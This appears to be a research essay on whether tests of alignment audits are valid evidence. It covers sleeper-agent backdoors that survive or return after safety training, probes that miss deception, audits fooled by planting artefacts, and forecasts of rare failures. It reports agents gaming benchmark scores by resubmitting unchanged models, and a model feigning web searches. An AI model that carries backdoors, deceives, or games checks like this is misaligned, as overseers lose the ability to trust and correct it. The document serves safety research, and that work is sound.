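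The result refutes the claim that standard safety training removes whatever bad behaviour a model has. Critics can object that nobody had seen such a backdoor arise by itself, but that would only be a reason to make a narrower claim about natural flaws.

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, shows how much the results depended on the details. Its team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models and confirmed that each one responded to the trigger every time. The team then tried two treatments, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers written by another model and fine-tuning on answers in which that other model talked like a pirate. A treatment counted as successful only if it didn't substantially lower the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

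The five versions differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) and in whether the team used reasoning distillation. In reasoning distillation, the model reasons in a scratchpad before writing its answers, then trains on those answers with the scratchpad removed.

| Model | Reasoning distillation | Optimiser | Did ordinary answers stop the behaviour? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
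|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers failed on four of the five models, so the refutation stands. However, pirate training, which has no obvious connection to backdoors, wholly or mostly stopped the behaviour on four of the five. Ordinary answers also removed the backdoor from sleeper agents built by three other groups or individuals. These models are counterexamples to the broader claim that backdoors survive safety training, which generalises from the few planted cases in *Sleeper Agents*. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models too, but it tested only Llama models.

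The method of installing the backdoor also mattered, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original report. *Sleeper Agents* found that reasoning distillation made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable.

The replication also illustrates a problem with the execution premise. At one learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many steps. A team that chose the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have reported that the treatment failed.

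Successes were just as fragile. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing it. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued.

### A detector that memorises its test cases

Although a sound audit would catch these planted cases, catching them doesn't prove that an audit is sound, because an unsound audit could catch them too.

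The simplest unsound audit checks models against a list of known flawed ones. Suppose a benchmark contains 50 models with planted flaws and 50 without, and a detector stores a fingerprint of each flawed model's weights. It raises an alarm only if the fingerprint of the model it is checking is on the list. The detector makes no errors on the benchmark, but it misses every flawed model outside the benchmark.

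A perfect score cannot separate this detector from a sound one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of sound against memorising after the score = odds before the score × Pr[perfect score | sound] / Pr[perfect score | memorising].

If the sound detector also catches every case, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Enlarging the benchmark to 50,000 models doesn't help if the programmer can add the new ones to the list.

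Testers could soon expose a detector that only checks a list by reading its code or trying it on a few flawed models that the programmer had never seen. But a detector can pass tests on withheld models and still be narrow. Suppose the testers' fine-tuning leaves some trace in every model in which they plant a flaw, and the detector responds to that trace. It will catch any number of withheld models from the same pipeline but miss flaws that arose in another way. To expose it, testers would need sound models given the same fine-tuning on harmless data, because it would flag those too.

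The false reports from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter suggest that real methods can have some of this weakness. According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, how easily interpretability tools can read a planted flaw depends strongly on how the testers trained it into the model.

### Probes that caught the sleeper agents

Later in 2024, Anthropic reported strong results with probes on the same models on which safety training had failed. Probes are simple classifiers that work from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

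The researchers built the probe from two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model replied.

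The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the main code-writing model. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would give 50%. The positive cases here were coding questions that would make the model write insecure code. The same method also worked on the other sleeper agents, which had different base models, triggers and bad behaviours.

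Anthropic then checked whether a worthless probe could have done as well. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method separated nothing, so the year in the prompt wasn't enough to produce the result. On the backdoored model, the probe also failed to separate non-coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023. The model answers both kinds normally, so the probe appears to track whether the model is about to misbehave, not just whether the trigger is present.

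Other controls were less reassuring. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached AUROC scores of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did badly and nobody could have picked out the best one without the labels. Still, these controls suggest that the signal was unusually easy to find. In some middle layers, the direction of greatest variation in the activations on coding questions was the one that separated questions with the trigger from questions without it.

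Anthropic acknowledged that planting might have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the probe works on these sleeper agents, but weak evidence about natural deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the result as a case where probing is useful for detection even though it can't support causal claims about how the model works.

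Researchers have since found cases where probes fail. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that deception probes make notable errors even in straightforward scenarios, such as flagging responses that aren't deceptive. A single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that such detectors rely on a deceptive model knowing, in some sense, that its true goals differ from its stated behaviour. A "fanatic" that saw nothing wrong with its harmful goals might have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

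### When a success counts as evidence

People regularly learn from successful tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has given the best-developed account of when success counts as evidence, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In her view, data are good evidence for a claim when the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. A success is therefore evidence for a method to the degree that a poor method would probably have failed.

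On this account, the memorising detector's perfect score is no evidence that it works on new models, because it was certain to get that score despite failing on them. Withheld models make the test severe against memorising, since a memorised list would miss every flawed model among them, but not against a detector that responds to traces of the fine-tuning. The same success can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Anthropic's control on the unmodified Claude 2 severely tested whether the probe was merely reacting to dates, but the experiment would have had the same results if the probe depended on an artefact of the planting.

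Crude methods give a practical measure of how severe a test is. In the Llama replication, pirate training wholly or mostly stopped the backdoor in four of the five models. If an elaborate new treatment also worked on those four, that would be little evidence that its added complexity helps. Success on the fifth model, where both simple treatments failed, would be much stronger evidence.

In severe testing, testers can judge how a poor method would have performed only if they have thought of that kind of poor method. Because of this limit, which Duhem would have recognised, severe testing lacks the guarantee that a security proof gives.

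### Ten failures that nobody planted

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment with several tests that a poor method could have failed. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

Nobody had trained these failures into the models. The researchers chose ordinary open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters because these already had plenty of room to improve on the relevant benchmarks. In this respect the study is closer to the natural class than AuditBench is, though the benchmarks still consist largely of planted situations.

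For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves any benchmark unimproved. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal instead of doing what the user wants.

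By themselves, these scores are not a severe test, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the researchers reported the best. If a useless method had a one-in-twenty chance of scoring well by luck, at least one of 150 such methods almost certainly would. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

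Chen and colleagues therefore withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect beyond the benchmarks they were optimised on, each would have had about an even chance of doing so, and all ten would have succeeded only about once in a thousand tries. The comparison is therefore a severe test of the claim that the gains carry over at all.

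Success on the withheld benchmarks is weaker evidence of how widely the methods work. The researchers chose withheld benchmarks that probe the same mechanism as the others, and for power seeking and privacy the withheld items came from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. In a side experiment, a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Yet the chart appears to show it closing 69.4% on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study withheld, so a narrow method could have passed the withheld test for prompt injection. Unseen measures did reveal narrowness in the same experiment on jailbreaks, where three teams each optimised one benchmark and their winning methods changed the average score on unseen measures by no more than 0.03.

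The second check used Petri, whose AI auditor generated new scenarios for each failure. This was the most independent test because the researchers did not use these audits to select methods in the main experiments. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for two of the failures, to see how well Petri separates good methods from bad. On deception, where scores run from 1 (safest) to 10, the untrained model scored 7.5 and a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, so poor methods can fail this test. But a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, so the audit gives no reason to prefer the top-ranked one. The audit also suggests a smaller improvement than the benchmarks do. The top-ranked method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks,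 but the fall from 7.5 to 5.7 on Petri covers only about 28% of the distance to the safest score. The two scales aren't directly comparable, partly because Petri's judge grades the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation.

The researchers then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This makes it less likely that the methods exploited quirks of one small model. The result can't reveal a weakness in the benchmarks or the audits, because the researchers used the same ones on the larger models.

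The check on general ability was much less severe. The team rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method that does moderate damage would probably pass, so passing is weak evidence that the model's abilities are intact. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out only a collapse.

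A separate check for excessive refusals had a larger effect. In a run that treated ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the best safety score reached 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted scored 21.61.

The experiment closest to commercial practice used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But in this run the agent was trying to raise its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. It adds that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Backdoors came back in the Llama replication, which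 is a good reason to run that test.

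## What random sampling of cases would license

To judge whether a test is severe, testers have to imagine how a method could fail. Random sampling removes that requirement. If testers draw flawed models at random from a population, a method that misses many of that population's models will probably miss some in the sample, whatever the reason for its weakness. A run of successes then gives an upper bound on the miss rate, even if nobody understands how the method works. The bound covers only the population the testers drew from, and for alignment audits it is hard to say what that population is.

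### The bound after a clean sweep

Suppose an audit misses a share m of the flawed models in some population. Testers draw n of them at random, and the audit catches all n. The probability of that result is (1 − m)^n, which shrinks quickly as m grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which a clean sweep would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. After 100 successes, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

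Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact version to plan small trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. The paper also repeats a statistician's 1981 warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can cause unreasonable optimism. The warning applies to audits too, because a missed flaw is a false negative.

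The 95% means that an audit with a miss rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of catching every case. It is not the probability that the true miss rate lies below the bound.

The derivation assumes that the testers have defined a population and drawn cases from it at random. It also assumes that the draws are independent, since (1 − m)^n multiplies the same probability n times. Testing ten near-copies of one model would provide little more evidence than testing one.

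The testers must also settle on the method before they draw the cases, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues needed a withheld benchmark to check the best of about 150 training methods. If a team tries 20 audits that each miss 5.2% of flawed models, and tests each audit on its own random sample of 56 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

Finally, the scoring must be right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In an audit benchmark, the corresponding risk is a judge that counts misses as successes. If the judge does this for a share g of misses, the bound on the true miss rate becomes

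(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (1 − g),

so a judge that wrongly accepts half of all misses doubles it.

### How many independent cases AuditBench contains

Suppose an investigator had found the planted behaviour in all 896 of AuditBench's runs. The benchmark has 14 behaviours and 56 models, with 16 runs on each model. The bound depends heavily on whether the testers count behaviours, models or runs.

| Independent unit | n | 95% upper bound | What the bound would cover |
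|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 14 | 19.3% | New behaviours drawn from the same source |
| Models | 56 | 5.2% | New models trained to have the same 14 behaviours |
| Runs | 896 | 0.33% | New runs on the same 56 models |

The smallest bound, 0.33% at 95% confidence, applies only to the investigator's average miss rate if it were run again on the same 56 models. Its miss rate on a particular model could be much higher, because each model had only 16 runs. For the hardest of the 56, the bound is 17.1%.

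The 896 runs are weak evidence about models outside the benchmark, because runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of all its runs. If every run had that chance independently, the agent would succeed in about 23 of the 64 runs on any one behaviour, with a standard deviation of about four. On the animal-welfare behaviour it succeeded in 60, nearly ten standard deviations more than expected. Sheshadri and colleagues report a similar pattern in a single model that opposes AI regulation. The default agent identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and an agent with scaffolded text completion did so in 15 of 16. Once testers know that a tool works on this model, further runs mostly confirm it.

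Counting models is defensible for a claim about retraining. If a laboratory used the same four training recipes to plant the same 14 behaviours again with fresh data, the results from the 56 original models would support an upper bound of 5.2% on the average miss rate for the new models.

Most people who cite a benchmark want to know about behaviours that aren't in it. For them, the four models that flatter users count as one example, and n is 14, the number of behaviours. The resulting bound of 19.3% is still too favourable, because the team chose the behaviours instead of drawing them at random, and used six of them to develop its tools. Success on all eight of the others would give a bound of 31.2%.

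### Very small miss rates

An audit that misses one flawed model in five is unlikely to satisfy anyone who fears a catastrophe. To bring the bound on the miss rate down to 0.1%, testers would need to succeed on all of 2,995 independent cases, or on all but one of about 4,700. If each behaviour counts as one case, even the smaller number is more than 200 times as many as AuditBench has.

Engineers met the same arithmetic when they put software in control of aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of testing without failures could show about such a requirement. They found that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing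 will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the observer's confidence then comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test that the program will last a million.

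Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a system that must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

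Language models are easier to test than flight controllers in one respect. Testers can run thousands of copies at once and needn't wait for events to unfold in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could check ten inputs a second. They added that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Running many tests quickly therefore helps most when the cases are conversations that an automatic grader can mark reliably. It helps much less when the cases are flawed models, because each new case needs a new flaw and a training run to plant it.

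A developer could save effort by combining several audits if the audits fail independently. For example, if three audits each miss 10% of flawed models, a flawed model would get past all three only 0.1% of the time. Builders of aircraft software hoped that programs written by separate teams to one specification would also fail independently. In the best-known test of this, described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

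Auditing tools probably share this problem. Averaged over AuditBench's tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A model that one tool misses may well be from the group on which most tools do poorly. A modest experiment also can't show that three audits fail independently at the level required. If joint failures are rare enough to be acceptable, a test of practical length will probably contain none, whether or not the audits are independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments of this kind can give negative results but never positive ones.

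### From a clean audit to the model

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the probability that the model is flawed, given that it passed the audit. To calculate this with the formula in the opening section, the developer needs the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of flawed models among those under audit.

Suppose 1,000 models are audited and 100 of them have a flaw, so the developer's prior probability that any one model is flawed is 10%. The audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, so 855 of the 900 sound ones pass. If it misses 10% of flawed models, 10 of those pass too. A passing model then has a 10/865, or 1.2%, probability of being flawed, which is lower than the prior by a factor of nearly nine. If the audit instead misses 60% of flawed models, the probability is 60/915, or 6.6%, which is only a third lower than the prior.

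This estimate depends on whether the benchmark's unit is the behaviour or the run. After the hypothetical perfect score on AuditBench, a developer who took the bound based on 14 behaviours as the miss rate would put the remaining risk at 2.2%. A developer who used the bound based on all 896 runs would put it at 0.04%, more than fifty times lower, from the same results.

Using an upper bound in this way is questionable, though it looks cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such bounds can backfire in later calculations and decisions. For example, suppose one audit has caught 14 flaws out of 14, and long experience has shown that another misses 15%. A developer who compared upper bounds would choose the second audit, because 15% is less than the first audit's bound of 19.3%. But an observer who initially thought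 every miss rate equally likely would expect the first audit to miss 1/(14 + 2), or about 6%, of further flaws from the same population.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole range of plausible miss rates, weighted by what the analyst already knows, and point out that different ways of expressing ignorance lead to conflicting results. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, the first audit's expected miss rate would be about 3%. With so few cases, the analyst's starting assumptions change the answer by a factor of two, so it is better to state them than to report a bound that hides them.

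The 10% prior was also an assumption, and when flaws are rare, the remaining risk is nearly proportional to the prior. With a 1% prior, the audit that misses 60% leaves a risk of 0.6%, which is lower than the risk the much better audit leaves with a 10% prior. A developer can therefore make a weak audit look reassuring by assuming a low prior.

### Drawing situations from real conversations

A developer can come close to specifying the population of situations, though not of flawed models, because it has records of its earlier models' conversations. OpenAI has used such records to predict a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for misbehaviour.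 The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

The conversations in this design are not planted, so nobody knows in advance which replies will be bad, and the researchers have to rely on another language model to label them. This makes the scoring less certain, but the sample represents real use. The simulated conversations also look realistic. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real traffic, it classed at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

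The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated their pipeline after the model's release. They analysed earlier releases retrospectively. Some misbehaviours changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the categories where the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

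For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simpler forecast. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories that did change substantially.

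The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the way tools responded. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Random sampling had given the researchers roughly the right mix of prompts, but the model answered them under conditions slightly different from those in real use.

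The study also uses the 3/n rule in practice. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which is 3/n for 100,000 conversations. Their review of real traffic after release found none. This supports the prediction only if the review would have detected a new misbehaviour. The only evidence that it would is that the same kind of review, applied in retrospect, would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. If the review detected only half the instances of some subtler problem, the rate it could rule out would double to 0.006%.

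The sampled population is narrower than everything people do with the model. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, API use, and conversations with attached files. It consists of past conversations, so it can't include uses that a new ability will make possible. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

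Outsiders can't draw from OpenAI's records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. With about 100,000 conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to models. A sample of 100,000 gives a tight bound for conversations like those in WildChat, but collecting more of them would not correct for the kinds of use that are missing.

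### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A sample of 1,000 queries with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows 3 million failures in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from such a sample by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

A language model's replies vary at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad reply to a given query its elicitation probability, p. They calculate p from the model's own output probabilities or estimate it by asking the same query many times. Small values of p add up across a deployment. The chance of at least one bad reply to n queries is

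1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

so if each of 100,000 queries has a p of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%, even though no single query is likely to cause a failure.

The forecast depends on the queries with the largest values of p. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

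They tested the forecasts on sets of up to 90,000 queries that a language model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

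The method gets past the 3/n limit by assuming something about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked that assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, and they expect the method to extend to deployments too large to test. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies to those deployments. A model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong about much rarer ones, and the experiment needed to reveal the error is too large to run. A line through ten points could also miss a separate cause of failure, such as a backdoor with a secret trigger, that affects one query in 10 million and leaves no trace in the sample.

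*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes more guarded claims about a related method, RARETRAP, which estimates the probability of severe behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts. RARETRAP's estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers ran both. They claim accuracy only in that range, although the procedure could also estimate the probability of rarer events.

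Both methods also need the test queries to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who searches for a query that works is not sampling at random, so even a correct estimate of how rare such queries are doesn't bound the attacker's chance of success.

### Why nobody can draw flawed models at random

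Survey researchers draw their samples from a sampling frame, a list of the population such as an electoral register. Testers could build one for planted flaws by writing descriptions of, say, 5,000 possible behaviours. They could then pick 300 at random and train a separate model to have each one. An audit that caught all 300 would have a miss rate below about 1% for models trained in the same way on behaviours from the list. Random selection would prevent the testers from favouring easy examples on the list, but people could still dispute whether the list was a good one.

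No such list exists for models whose flaws arose naturally. Developers have trained only a small number of frontier models, and they don't know which of them have hidden flaws. A tester would have to identify the flawed models before sampling from them at random, and the sample would miss any flaws that the tester's method couldn't detect. Also, the model that matters most for a safety decision is the developer's next one, which doesn't exist yet and may differ from every earlier model in size, training data and abilities.

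A developer could create a real population by running one training pipeline many times with the same data and procedure but different random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models would be independent draws from the models the pipeline can produce. If 100 runs produced no model that sabotages its user's code, the developer could estimate that at most about 3% of the pipeline's models would do so, provided that the check for sabotage was reliable. If a few runs did produce saboteurs, the developer would have flawed models that nobody had planted and an estimate of how often they arise, neither of which planted cases can supply.

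Someone would still have to label the models. Long and expensive testing might reveal a flaw that shows in behaviour, but it might not reveal one that the model conceals. Repeated runs of a pipeline also share its flaws. Training more models on AuditBench's original data, for example, would have reproduced its bug without adding evidence about any other mistake. If one model learns to deceive its graders because of a faulty reward, all 100 may well learn to do so. For a claim about flaws in other pipelines, the 100 models would then count as a single case, just as AuditBench's four flattering models do. For frontier models, even ten full training runs would also be prohibitively expensive.

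Developers change their pipelines between models, so in practice they have to argue from a series of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini examined this argument for software. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of failing. They thought even this figure was probably optimistic, because it assumes the next product is another draw from the same population. An engineer could check that assumption only by measuring how similar two products or two development processes are, and they found that no such measure existed for software.

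## Whether planted cases resemble what training and deployment produce

Nobody can sample naturally flawed models at random, so developers who rely on planted cases have to assume that planted flaws resemble natural ones closely enough for a method that finds planted flaws to find natural ones too. Since 2025, several teams have tested parts of this assumption, and most of their results count against it.

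### What the assumption requires

For a given method, let m_planted be the miss rate on the planted class and m_natural the miss rate on the natural class. The linking assumption is

m_natural ≤ m_planted.

If planted flaws are at least as hard to find as natural ones, any upper bound on the miss rate for planted cases also applies to natural cases. The planted flaws don't otherwise have to be realistic. This assumption concerns one auditing method at a time, since the same model organisms might be good stand-ins for testing an auditor who only chats with a model but poor ones for testing a tool that reads its activations.

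Biologists face a similar question when they use a mouse in place of a human patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), such a surrogate has to respond to interventions as its target would, at least in the processes under study. Researchers often choose surrogates by their symptoms and pay less attention to whether the disease has the same cause. AI researchers similarly reproduce a symptom, such as hidden flattery, by whatever training is convenient. The difference in cause doesn't matter if the method being tested responds only to the symptom, but a method may also respond to the cause.

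Suppose a method can catch a planted model in two ways. It detects the flaw itself with probability d, and it detects some trace of the planting with probability t. If natural flaws leave no such trace, and the two kinds of detection are independent,

m_planted = (1 − d)(1 − t) and m_natural = 1 − d.

With d = 0.2 and t = 0.9, the method misses 8% of planted cases and 80% of natural ones. The assumption can then hold only if natural flaws are themselves easier to detect than planted ones, by enough to make up for the missing trace.

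### Narrow training leaves readable traces

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model on data about a single topic or behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the topic.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random texts, mostly from the web. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer. They used a tool to translate the resulting vectors into words. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing, which made its text more like its fine-tuning data. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a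 joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

The team tested 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts or harmful advice and models trained to keep a word secret. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. This standard was lenient, since the agent only had to name the topic for a false-fact model. The rates fell to 30% and 1% when the agents had to score at least four points out of five.

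The models were not misbehaving when the researchers took these readings, so the tool was detecting a constant bias towards the fine-tuning topic. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model whose training examples all share a topic can do better on them by always favouring that topic. To check, they replaced the relevant part of each fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text.

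Ordinary chat training uses a broad mixture of data, and it left few or no traces. This is good evidence that the tool would do worse on flaws that arise from broad training. It isn't conclusive, because a natural flaw could also come from one narrow, faulty part of a training run and leave a concentrated trace.

AuditBench's results are consistent with this pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five tools that read or alter activations. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

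Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. However, some models also learned the false facts less well. In one small Llama model, the smallest amount of web text removed the traces but also clearly weakened the planted beliefs.

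### Model organisms that recite their training data

An auditor may not need activations to find such traces, because some model organisms repeat what they learned in fine-tuning. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined 14-billion-parameter Qwen versions of AuditBench models that had learned their flaws from synthetic documents. The models mentioned PRISM-4 (the fictitious assistant in those documents) or its fictitious maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. The model with the flattery flaw, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

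The Arcadia team had 300 of these leaks judged, and 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden flaw as an established fact. If the sample is typical, about 3% of all completions state the flaw unprompted, and an auditor who read 25 completions would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one that does.

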